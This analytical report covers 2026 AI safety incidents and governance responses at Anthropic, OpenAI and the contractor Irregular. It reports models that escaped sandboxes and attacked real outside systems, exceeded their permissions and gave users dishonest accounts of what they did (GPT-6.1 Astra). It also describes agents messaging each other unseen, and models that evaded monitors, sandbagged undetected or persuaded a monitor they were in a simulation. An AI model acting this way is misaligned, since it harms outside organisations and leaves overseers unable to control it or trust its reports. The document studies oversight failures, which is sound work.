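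Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized firm. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the firm and ran a background check on it, but the name matched a little-known real domain. The model's instructions gave the target's addresses inside Irregular's network, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed there. In a handful of runs, it attacked the real domain instead.

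The two companies describe the instructions differently. Irregular stresses that nothing told the models to go outside the exercise, while Anthropic stresses that its prompts neither limited where Claude could search nor listed which systems were part of the exercise. Both descriptions can be true, and either company could have added the missing limits with one more sentence in the prompt.

Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario". That fits the name clash that led to the Opus 4.7 incident, but Anthropic reported that its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. All three shared the open connection, so the name clash cannot be the main cause. In an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that "the isolation guards were not set up as they were intended" and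 blamed human error and time pressure. He added that the fix was straightforward and had taken less than a day.

Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations on the model due for release and at least one other for comparison. The Claude runs that went wrong lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each. If a 34-hour run starts as soon as the model arrives, it leaves between 14 and 38 hours to read and report the results. During OpenAI's 2024 launches, the worry was that short testing would miss a danger in the model, but in the 2026 cyber tests the lack of time also made the tests themselves more dangerous.

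Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor way to catch such a rare fault. Irregular put the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If staff had read a random 5% of those transcripts, they would have had only a 26% chance of seeing any of the six. The logs are also hard to judge, because most of what a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack. Checking the connection before the first run would have taken minutes and would probably have revealed the mistake in every affected environment.

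### Where the handoffs failed

The companies' reports establish some of these failures, while others are inference.

The clearest failure was in coordination between the people who wrote Anthropic's prompt and the people who set up Irregular's network. Both companies agree that the prompt and the environment contradicted each other and that nobody noticed, but they have not explained who was supposed to check. Lahav accepted that the controls were wrong, and Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude for making repairs, but the next test still needs one named person to confirm that the network is closed. Irregular has since promised a clearer process for recording each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. This suggests that the earlier records were incomplete or that the two sides read them differently, though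 neither company has published them.

At OpenAI, the leaders who handled incidents were not told about the agents' behaviour. The team that saw the problem in May may have failed to report it, or it may have told someone who did not pass it on.

By 27 June, OpenAI's infrastructure staff had traced the activity to ExploitGym, so they knew it came from a hacking test. They may have let it continue because they expected such a test to produce alarming traffic. If so, they knew the test's purpose but not its limits, and could not tell whether the model was attacking its practice target or OpenAI's network.

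Several developers used the same contractor, Irregular, with mixed effects. The same mistake affected four companies, and for months none of them knew that the others were exposed to it. But Irregular was the only party that could see the problem across all four, and after Anthropic reported it, Irregular told all the affected developers within days.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's response. Anthropic had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that watches for a model trying to leave a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who receive models with reduced cyber safeguards must now agree to a set of practices. Testers should keep the sandbox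 offline by default, verify this before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. They should also phrase limits in the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks it uses to train unreleased models. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some were waiting for a manual review. The company suspects that flawed tasks contributed to the incidents, because a model that can succeed only by cheating learns to get round limits. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's production models did not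 misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the pause, although it used a far higher concentration of flawed tasks than ordinary training would.

This was Anthropic's second attempt in 2026 to clean up its training tasks. In April it had frozen changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms and left flawed tasks in training. On-call staff at OpenAI may have made the same kind of mistake in June.

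In early April, more than three months before discovering the incidents, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that included reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Anthropic concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". A contractor's environment containing an unreleased Claude model stayed open while the engineers strengthened the company's own systems.

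OpenAI now requires high-risk tests to run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, with no internet access, even indirectly through another service. Monitors check the models' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also plans to specify who may stop a test, who isolates systems and who approves a restart. It had shut down the research model by 25 July, but found and stopped another checkpoint of the same family on 29 July. It separately paused some other training that summer.

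The 30-minute rule is the most useful of these changes because the monitoring worked in June. The tool raised an alert and the responders found the right test, but they let it run. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false.

Most evidence that the changes work comes from the companies' own tests on past incidents. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic tested its new tools on its own incidents. The live classifier caught the behaviour reliably, but the monitors that review written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. OpenAI relies partly on a similar method, so its claim deserves some caution, although its monitors also examine actions. Both companies built their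 tools after studying the incidents they used as tests. A better trial would be for an outside group to plant a fault, such as an open connection in a harmless practice environment, and measure how long the staff take to find it.

Anthropic scanned its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach outside systems, but several misconfigurations that models had used. METR may be able to learn more, because its agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks and covers staff interviews and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood covered a single week.

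### A written handoff for a dangerous test

Much of this could have gone into one short document that the safety team, the network owner and any contractor sign before the first run. Each entry below addresses a failure from the summer of 2026.

| Entry | What it should record | The failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Every system the model may attack, an instruction to leave all others alone, and a fresh check of invented names | A fictional company shared its name with a real domain |
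| Internet access | Whether the test needs it, who checked the connection from inside the sandbox, and when | Anthropic's prompt and Irregular's environment contradicted each other |
| Shared services | Every internal service the model can reach, and who owns it | OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a service meant for something else |
| Model | The exact checkpoint, the safeguards removed, who approved this, and any earlier attempt to leave a test | Observations from May did not change the tests in July |
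| Tasks | Evidence that each one has a solution within the limits | Agents went looking elsewhere when the intended route was blocked |
| Monitoring | Who is watching, what is normal for this test, and what ends a run automatically | Responders let a suspicious run continue |
| Stopping and restarting | Who may stop the test without asking, and who must approve a restart | OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding a serious compromise |
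| Notification | Who tells the affected organisations and the contractor's other customers, and by when | Google heard in late July about a test from May |

The internet entry should require a choice about whether to allow a live connection, because some tests have good reason to use one. Irregular argues that realistic attacks sometimes need it. But on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. If a test needs the internet, the monitoring entry has to be much stricter, and someone should be able to cut the connection at once.

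The document should expire whenever the model, the prompt or the environment changes. A late checkpoint would therefore need a new signature, though most entries could stay the same. Filling in the document might take half a day, which is a lot for a job that lasts two or three days. The developer sets the deadline, so it should add half a day rather than expect the contractor to fit the extra work into the original schedule.

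A form could have helped OpenAI on 27 June, even though it could not have revealed a software flaw that nobody had yet discovered. If the form had required staff to immediately end any run that probed the network outside its sandbox, the on-call staff would not have had to decide whether this one looked serious enough to stop.

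## GPT-6 Astra and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, while OpenAI was still rebuilding its research systems after the Hugging Face incident, it had to decide how to handle GPT-6 Astra, a new model that was considerably better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first warning that the model might need the company's strictest protections. On 28 September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to exceed its permissions. Tests had delayed GPT-6 Astra and stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas in 2024 and 2025 OpenAI had hurried its testers or overruled them.

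### The formal process

On paper, OpenAI's process starts with two staff reports. The capabilities report sets out what a model can do in each area of danger the company tracks, and the safeguards report explains how the protections work and how they performed in tests. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the reports and recommends what the model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and has the final say under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

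OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. A Critical rating therefore restricts the capability team's daily work.

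OpenAI tracks three kinds of danger under the framework: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Dishonesty towards users is not one of them. In April 2025 the company was still developing tests for some related problems, such as a model that deliberately underperforms or undermines its safeguards. It also moved persuasion, the subject of the dispute over GPT-4o's rating, out of the framework.

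In May 2026 OpenAI introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under Californian law and the EU Code. In it the company accepts the Code's duty to justify the risks it takes, and treats a single round of elicitation as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. The document is less precise about who decides. It states that a model "may be approved" once the remaining risk is acceptable, and leaves further detail on deployment decisions to the Preparedness Framework. In August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment.

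### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 6 August, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI initially concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

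OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the safeguards were ready. Acting on "cannot rule out" was sensible because the capability team could otherwise have continued under the old rules for the three and a half weeks that proof took.

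OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives the evidence for the final rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new set from 20 serious flaws, only recently made public, in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and also used two previously unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a browser opened a file, and it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

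The expert sessions matter most for the rating, because a benchmark of known flaws cannot show whether a model can find unknown ones in hardened systems. The sessions also take longer than automated tests, so a rule that imposes the restrictions before the experts finish is especially useful.

Two days before the launch, OpenAI announced in a single post both the Critical rating and its judgement that the safeguards were good enough for release. Outsiders had very little time to question either. The formal process may have worked exactly as written, but readers cannot check this from the announcements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, which do not mention the SAG's advice or name the people who approved the release.

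OpenAI released Astra in stages. A small group of testers got access to the advanced hacking functions first, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses such requests. On OpenAI's set of known tricks for getting round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give about an 83% chance that at least one worked. OpenAI therefore also uses misuse classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Axios noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that these limits will also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

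### The pauses and the shortage of secure environments

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer and autumn, and news reports often treated them as one pause.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What had to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the Hugging Face incident, then restored one at a time | A more limited and secure way to run code |
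| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security rules for its training environment |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | From 7 August, job by job | A move to stricter environments |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, after a second incident | 11 days, until 1 October | Removal of the models' internet access |

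OpenAI's post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says that jobs could resume only in environments that met the stricter rules. Many Astra jobs were still waiting for engineers to move and upgrade the environments they ran in. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work.

OpenAI's decision to put safety work first in the queue was one of the better ones in this episode. A queue ordered by size or commercial value would probably have put large training runs first, and the new security rules would then have delayed the tests needed to judge the model. Putting safety work first also let some testing proceed while training was paused, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait. One weakness, which Anthropic's rule shares, is that the company decides what counts as safety work.

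### What monitoring costs

OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL training. In August, it required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. For Astra, it extended this requirement to all tool use by the model.

In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

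OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between jobs. The increase for a whole reinforcement learning run is smaller, because only part of the compute goes to inference, in which the model attempts tasks, and the rest goes to updating the model. If the attempts use 70% of a run's compute, monitoring adds 14% to the total. A team would have to make about a sixth fewer attempts to fit monitoring within a fixed allowance of inference compute.

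Monitoring that takes so many resources gives the capability team a reason to ask for less of it, perhaps by checking only one run in five. OpenAI was right to make the requirement depend on the model's ability and its use of tools, because this gives research managers less room to decide that a particular run looks harmless. Random checks would take fewer resources but would probably miss a rare break-out, as in Irregular's tests.

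### An alignment test before internal use

Along with Astra, OpenAI introduced a check that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". A bad result on a blocking test stops the next step until someone has dealt with it. Many alignment tests only inform a later decision, as OpenAI's deception tests did in April 2025.

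The start of internal use is a good time for such a check because the model gains a lot of access then. In training it runs in a sandbox, but once employees begin to use it, they can connect it to the wider internet, their Slack messages, the company's code and its internal systems, as OpenAI explained in November. A model that exceeds its permissions could use that access to do serious damage weeks before anyone reviews it for public release.

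OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which a limited number of staff tried earlier in the year. They saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused their access. The company turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

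A blocking test would have stopped that model only if someone had already thought of the right test. The next model may fail in another unforeseen way, so a model that passes should go through a small, closely monitored trial before general access. OpenAI's overview does not specify the pass mark for the new check or who may grant an exception. OpenAI could easily publish both without revealing the test questions.

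### How well Astra behaved in tests

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one experiment, testers used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face incident, and left nearby security systems exposed as bait. Sol attacked the bait in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That difference is much too large to be chance, but Astra might still attack occasionally. The post does not give the number of tests, and even in 100 tests, a model that took the bait 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Astra may also have recognised the situation, since it closely resembled a famous incident.

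OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's programming tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result is harder to interpret because Astra is also harder to monitor, according to the same overview. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

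Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitors catch 80 cases. If Astra gets half as many flags, 40, but the monitors catch only 60% of its misbehaviour, it has misbehaved about 67 times. Astra would then misbehave a third less often than Sol, even though it got half as many flags. These detection rates are invented, and the rate would fall less for monitors that examine actions as well as reasoning. OpenAI could estimate the actual difference by having people review a random sample of unflagged tasks from both models.

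OpenAI published the decline itself, said it took the trend seriously, and noted that most of the evasion happened because testers had asked for it. But OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second layer of defence in case alignment failed, and monitoring had become weaker while the model became more dangerous.

### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model in training got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. It did this by exploiting a faulty setting in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that a second model, which was monitoring the training, detected this. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and cut them off from the internet before resuming.

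OpenAI responded much more firmly than it had to the warnings of June and July, but the containment had failed again. In August OpenAI had described network controls designed so that one compromised job or service would not by itself give a model unauthorised internet access, yet in September one faulty setting seems to have been enough to do so. The restart in August had depended on OpenAI's own judgement that the new requirements were in place, and nobody has published the evidence for that judgement.

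### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra during that pause, but the model was not one of those whose training it had stopped. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes it at length. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, named two areas in which the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra:

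- Deception. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken and which it had not.
- Scope authorisation. It pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The two faults make each other worse. A user can often undo an unauthorised action after reading an honest report of it, but has little chance of doing so if the report leaves the action out.

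It is less clear who made the decision. Three reports attribute it to OpenAI as a whole: Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Jain explained the decision publicly, and Altman told CNBC that it was a matter of normal course because the model would not have been good for users. These accounts don't show whether the SAG gave advice. It may not have needed to, since dishonesty is not one of the three dangers it tracks. But for a model with Critical hacking ability, a tendency to exceed its permissions is also a hacking risk, and OpenAI had treated it as one before releasing Astra.

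One improvement in the new model was that it showed less of what OpenAI calls "laziness", such as giving up when a task becomes hard. Jain said there is a trade-off, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) describes it as a balance between working independently and taking shortcuts. A model that rarely gives up has more opportunities to do something it should not. Suppose the old model abandons 40 of 100 hard tasks and exceeds its permissions in 5% of the other 60, for an average of three violations. If the new model abandons only ten and has the same 5% rate, it averages 4.5. Users would see 50% more violations, although the rate on the tasks the model did not abandon was unchanged.

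Testers should therefore report violations per task attempted as well as per task assigned. If only the rate per assigned task has risen, clearer permission rules might be enough. If both rates have risen, the training has probably taught the model to ignore limits. OpenAI has not published figures showing which happened. Persistence alone would not explain the model's false reports to users.

OpenAI kept the base model, the version from before reinforcement learning. According to Engadget, the company would look for the cause of the problems, then retrain the model with rewards for the correct behaviour and use it for later GPT-6 models. That is reasonable if reinforcement learning caused the faults. If they come from the base model, new rewards may only teach it to hide the faults, so the investigation should finish before retraining starts.

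The contrast with the flattering update to GPT-4o is encouraging. This time the researchers had test results rather than an impression, and OpenAI gave those results more weight than the progress on laziness. It also kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o update to treat deception as a possible reason to block a release.

Still, this was a fairly easy case for the safety team to win. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and customers could keep using it. OpenAI lost some reinforcement learning and a few months at most, and it kept the most expensive part of the work. Politicians and the press were also pressuring the company over its agents' break-ins. thezvi praised the decision but said OpenAI could easily skip one version because the release cycle had become too fast anyway. A harder test would be a model that fails its release checks when a rival has just taken the lead and OpenAI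 has nothing new to sell.

### Safety cases during training

Also on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier RL run. The company calls that standard "an aspirational north star" and admits that new abilities make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. The proposal partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that developers begin their safety cases with a finished model.

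The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical part of the plan. Staff and AI agents would check the training tasks for ways to cheat, and the graders would penalise any cheating that remained. Developers would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and work would have to stop if the rate exceeded a set limit. They would hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, so that training does not teach it to write reasoning that earns a better grade. They would also use checkpoints from current training runs to attack their own sandboxes, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity.

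The rules on who approves a training run and who answers for it may matter more. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders, including the research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The research leaders would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI could also trace where a badly behaved model had supplied training data or grades for other models, in order to undo the effects.

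The EU Code doesn't specify whose view prevails when the head of research and the person monitoring risk disagree. Under the veto, either can stop the training run. The veto would also give the head of safety more power over training than the SAG has over release, since leadership can reject the SAG's advice. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or public deployment. OpenAI should extend the veto to both. Otherwise, the head of safety could stop a model's training but only advise against its release.

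Performance reviews are a promising way to give the capability team a reason to care about safety, though they could discourage research leaders from reporting incidents. A manager should lose credit for hiding a problem or ignoring a warning, and gain some for stopping a run early. thezvi wants more people to hold a veto, including the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the power isn't confined to one level of management. He would also count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it. Counting blocked attempts seems clearly right, because they reveal the model's tendencies almost as well as successful ones.

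By November OpenAI had built part of the plan into its systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that authorises research jobs. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The job gets an identification number, and each time it needs output from the model, the machine running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor or a person cancels the number, the output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request. OpenAI put the control on the machines that run the models, rather than in the code for individual jobs, because researchers constantly change that code.

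Control Room enforces a written policy, so busy researchers cannot forget to follow it. It can confirm that someone has approved a safety case, but not that the case is sound. The 35 seconds also start only after a person or an automated monitor has decided to stop the job. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. When people make the decision, almost all of the delay comes before Control Room receives the order. Automatic stops are much faster, and in dangerous tests that speed would justify a fair number of false alarms.

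On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's protections from research to public release. Safety cases remained part of the process, and OpenAI accepted that demanding stronger evidence throughout training would slow its releases. It also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that a sandbox alone is not enough to contain a capable model.

### Who judges whether the bar is high enough

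OpenAI argues that its new checks act earlier, before a model has enough access or customers to do much harm. The events of September support this. A monitor caught the model that had reached the internet, and alignment tests stopped GPT-6.1 before the public could use it. An OpenAI spokesperson made the same point in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*: "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down."

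The spokesperson was answering David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and resigned in the autumn. He argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, and that AI developers need the layered protections and slow planning of nuclear plants and airports. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* says Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including Astra's system card. That gives his view some weight, because he would have seen how much time the testers had and what happened to their objections. But the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the idea that OpenAI always launches.

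The deeper objection is that OpenAI writes the standard, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. A company with lax standards could also announce that a model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain's published remarks give the direction of the two regressions but not their size. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra or alarmingly bad, or whether GPT-6 Astra had only just passed. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that OpenAI has also dismissed Jasmine Wang, one of the leaders of its safety case programme, and two of her colleagues.

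Outside assessors could help. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether hard testing can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case has to support claims on these points, so an assessor who rejects one would damage the whole argument.

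Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The limit on publishing what employees say is probably the most damaging, because disagreements between teams often leave little written record.

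OpenAI itself says companies should not be left to set their own standards. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements. Around 1 December, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on common thresholds and prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses one. According to OpenAI, shared standards would let careful companies continue without losing ground to less careful ones. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards.

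The company suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that figures from different companies are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' figures, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator could use a perplexity threshold to decide roughly when to look more closely at a model. The threshold could not have separated GPT-6.1 from GPT-6 Astra, because the important differences between them were in honesty and obedience to limits.

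OpenAI could answer part of the objection without waiting for a law by publishing GPT-6.1's alignment scores beside GPT-6 Astra's, with the pass marks and the date it set them. Since OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, the scores would give attackers little to exploit. Later GPT-6 models built from the same base would then have a public standard to meet, and the assessors could check whether OpenAI had lowered it.

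## OpenAI's merger of safety and research, and the disputes that followed

OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive in July 2026, eleven weeks before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) says that Wired first reported the changes on 10 July.

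The break-in at Hugging Face began the next day, but it is poor evidence against the merger because all three warnings that OpenAI missed came under the old structure.

### One manager for both teams

Chen's reason for the change was that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to his statement to Wired, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The argument has some merit. A manager in charge of both teams can make sure that the testers get the low-refusal version of a model on time, and can include safety staff when researchers discuss which training method to use.

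A shared manager can also settle arguments over computing power. In 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned and complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that OpenAI then closed the team and spread its members across the research organisation. According to Stan, the July merger was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

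The opposing worry is that safety research could lose its independence. A safety researcher whose finding delays a launch now works for an executive who is also responsible for research. Even if that executive never threatens anyone, if she decides on promotions and new posts, her staff will soon learn which objections she finds helpful or tiresome.

Disagreements may also stop reaching senior managers. Suppose the safety team wants five more days for hacking tests and the research team offers three. If the teams have separate managers who cannot agree, someone above them must hear both arguments and decide. If the teams share a manager, she can settle on four days herself. The Safety Advisory Group then reads the test report and may never learn that the testers had asked for five.

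OpenAI can still satisfy the EU Code's rule on conflicts of interest by giving the monitoring role to someone other than Glaese. As at most developers, its testers also remain a separate group, under Jain, so the merger changed whom they report to but not who runs the tests.

The merger complicates one of OpenAI's better ideas, the veto over training runs that it proposed in September. If Glaese is the research leader who reviews a run, Jain may have to veto a run that her own manager has approved. OpenAI could protect her by letting her take objections straight to the board's Safety and Security Committee and by requiring the committee's consent to remove her from the post.

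The results so far are mildly encouraging. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra under the merged structure, so a shared manager does not prevent the company from holding a model back. But outsiders cannot see objections that were never escalated beyond a vice president.

### Who holds the whole picture

In August, OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed in public about whether the Preparedness team still existed. The team tested models for catastrophic risks, including GPT-4o during a hurried week in May 2024. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

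OpenAI replied on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin added OpenAI's answer to her article and admitted she should have asked for it before publishing.

In both accounts, different people are responsible for different subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people still make up a team. The difference is partly one of wording, but it matters who, if anyone, considers the subjects together.

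Subject ownership has advantages. Judging whether a model's advice would help a novice grow a virus takes different knowledge from judging an attack on a web browser. A person who follows one subject through several generations of models learns which scores are normal and which tests are broken. Subject ownership also makes it clear whom to ask when a model may have crossed a threshold, as Astra may have done in hacking that same month.

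Some dangers span more than one subject. A model might be just below the thresholds for both hacking and self-improvement, and the owner of each subject would correctly report that it had passed. Yet a model that can do much of a researcher's job and also break into the company's training systems is more worrying than either result alone would indicate. Owners may also apply different standards to similar evidence. One may restrict work as soon as they "cannot rule out" a danger, while another waits for proof.

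Other dangers fall outside all three subjects. OpenAI's agents left each other messages for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and hacking and biology scores don't measure that messaging. GPT-6.1 Astra's main faults were also outside the three subjects, but Jain's staff caught them, so someone was checking for problems beyond the three lists.

OpenAI presumably expects Jain to keep track of the whole picture, since all three leaders report to her. But she also runs the rest of safety systems, and a manager who receives three summaries will see less than a team that works across the subjects every day. Engadget noted in July that OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness, hired earlier in the year. The August statement that Constantin quotes does not mention that post, so it is unclear what the Head of Preparedness now does.

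The Safety Advisory Group could put the findings together, but it doesn't see them until the reports are finished. An easy improvement would be to add a section to every capabilities report on how the findings interact and what none of the subject owners tested, written by someone who isn't responsible for any of the subjects.

### The three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with people outside the company. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on alignment evaluations and monitorability and also took part in the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead the safety case programme. OpenAI published the programme's proposal for training runs around the time of the dismissals.

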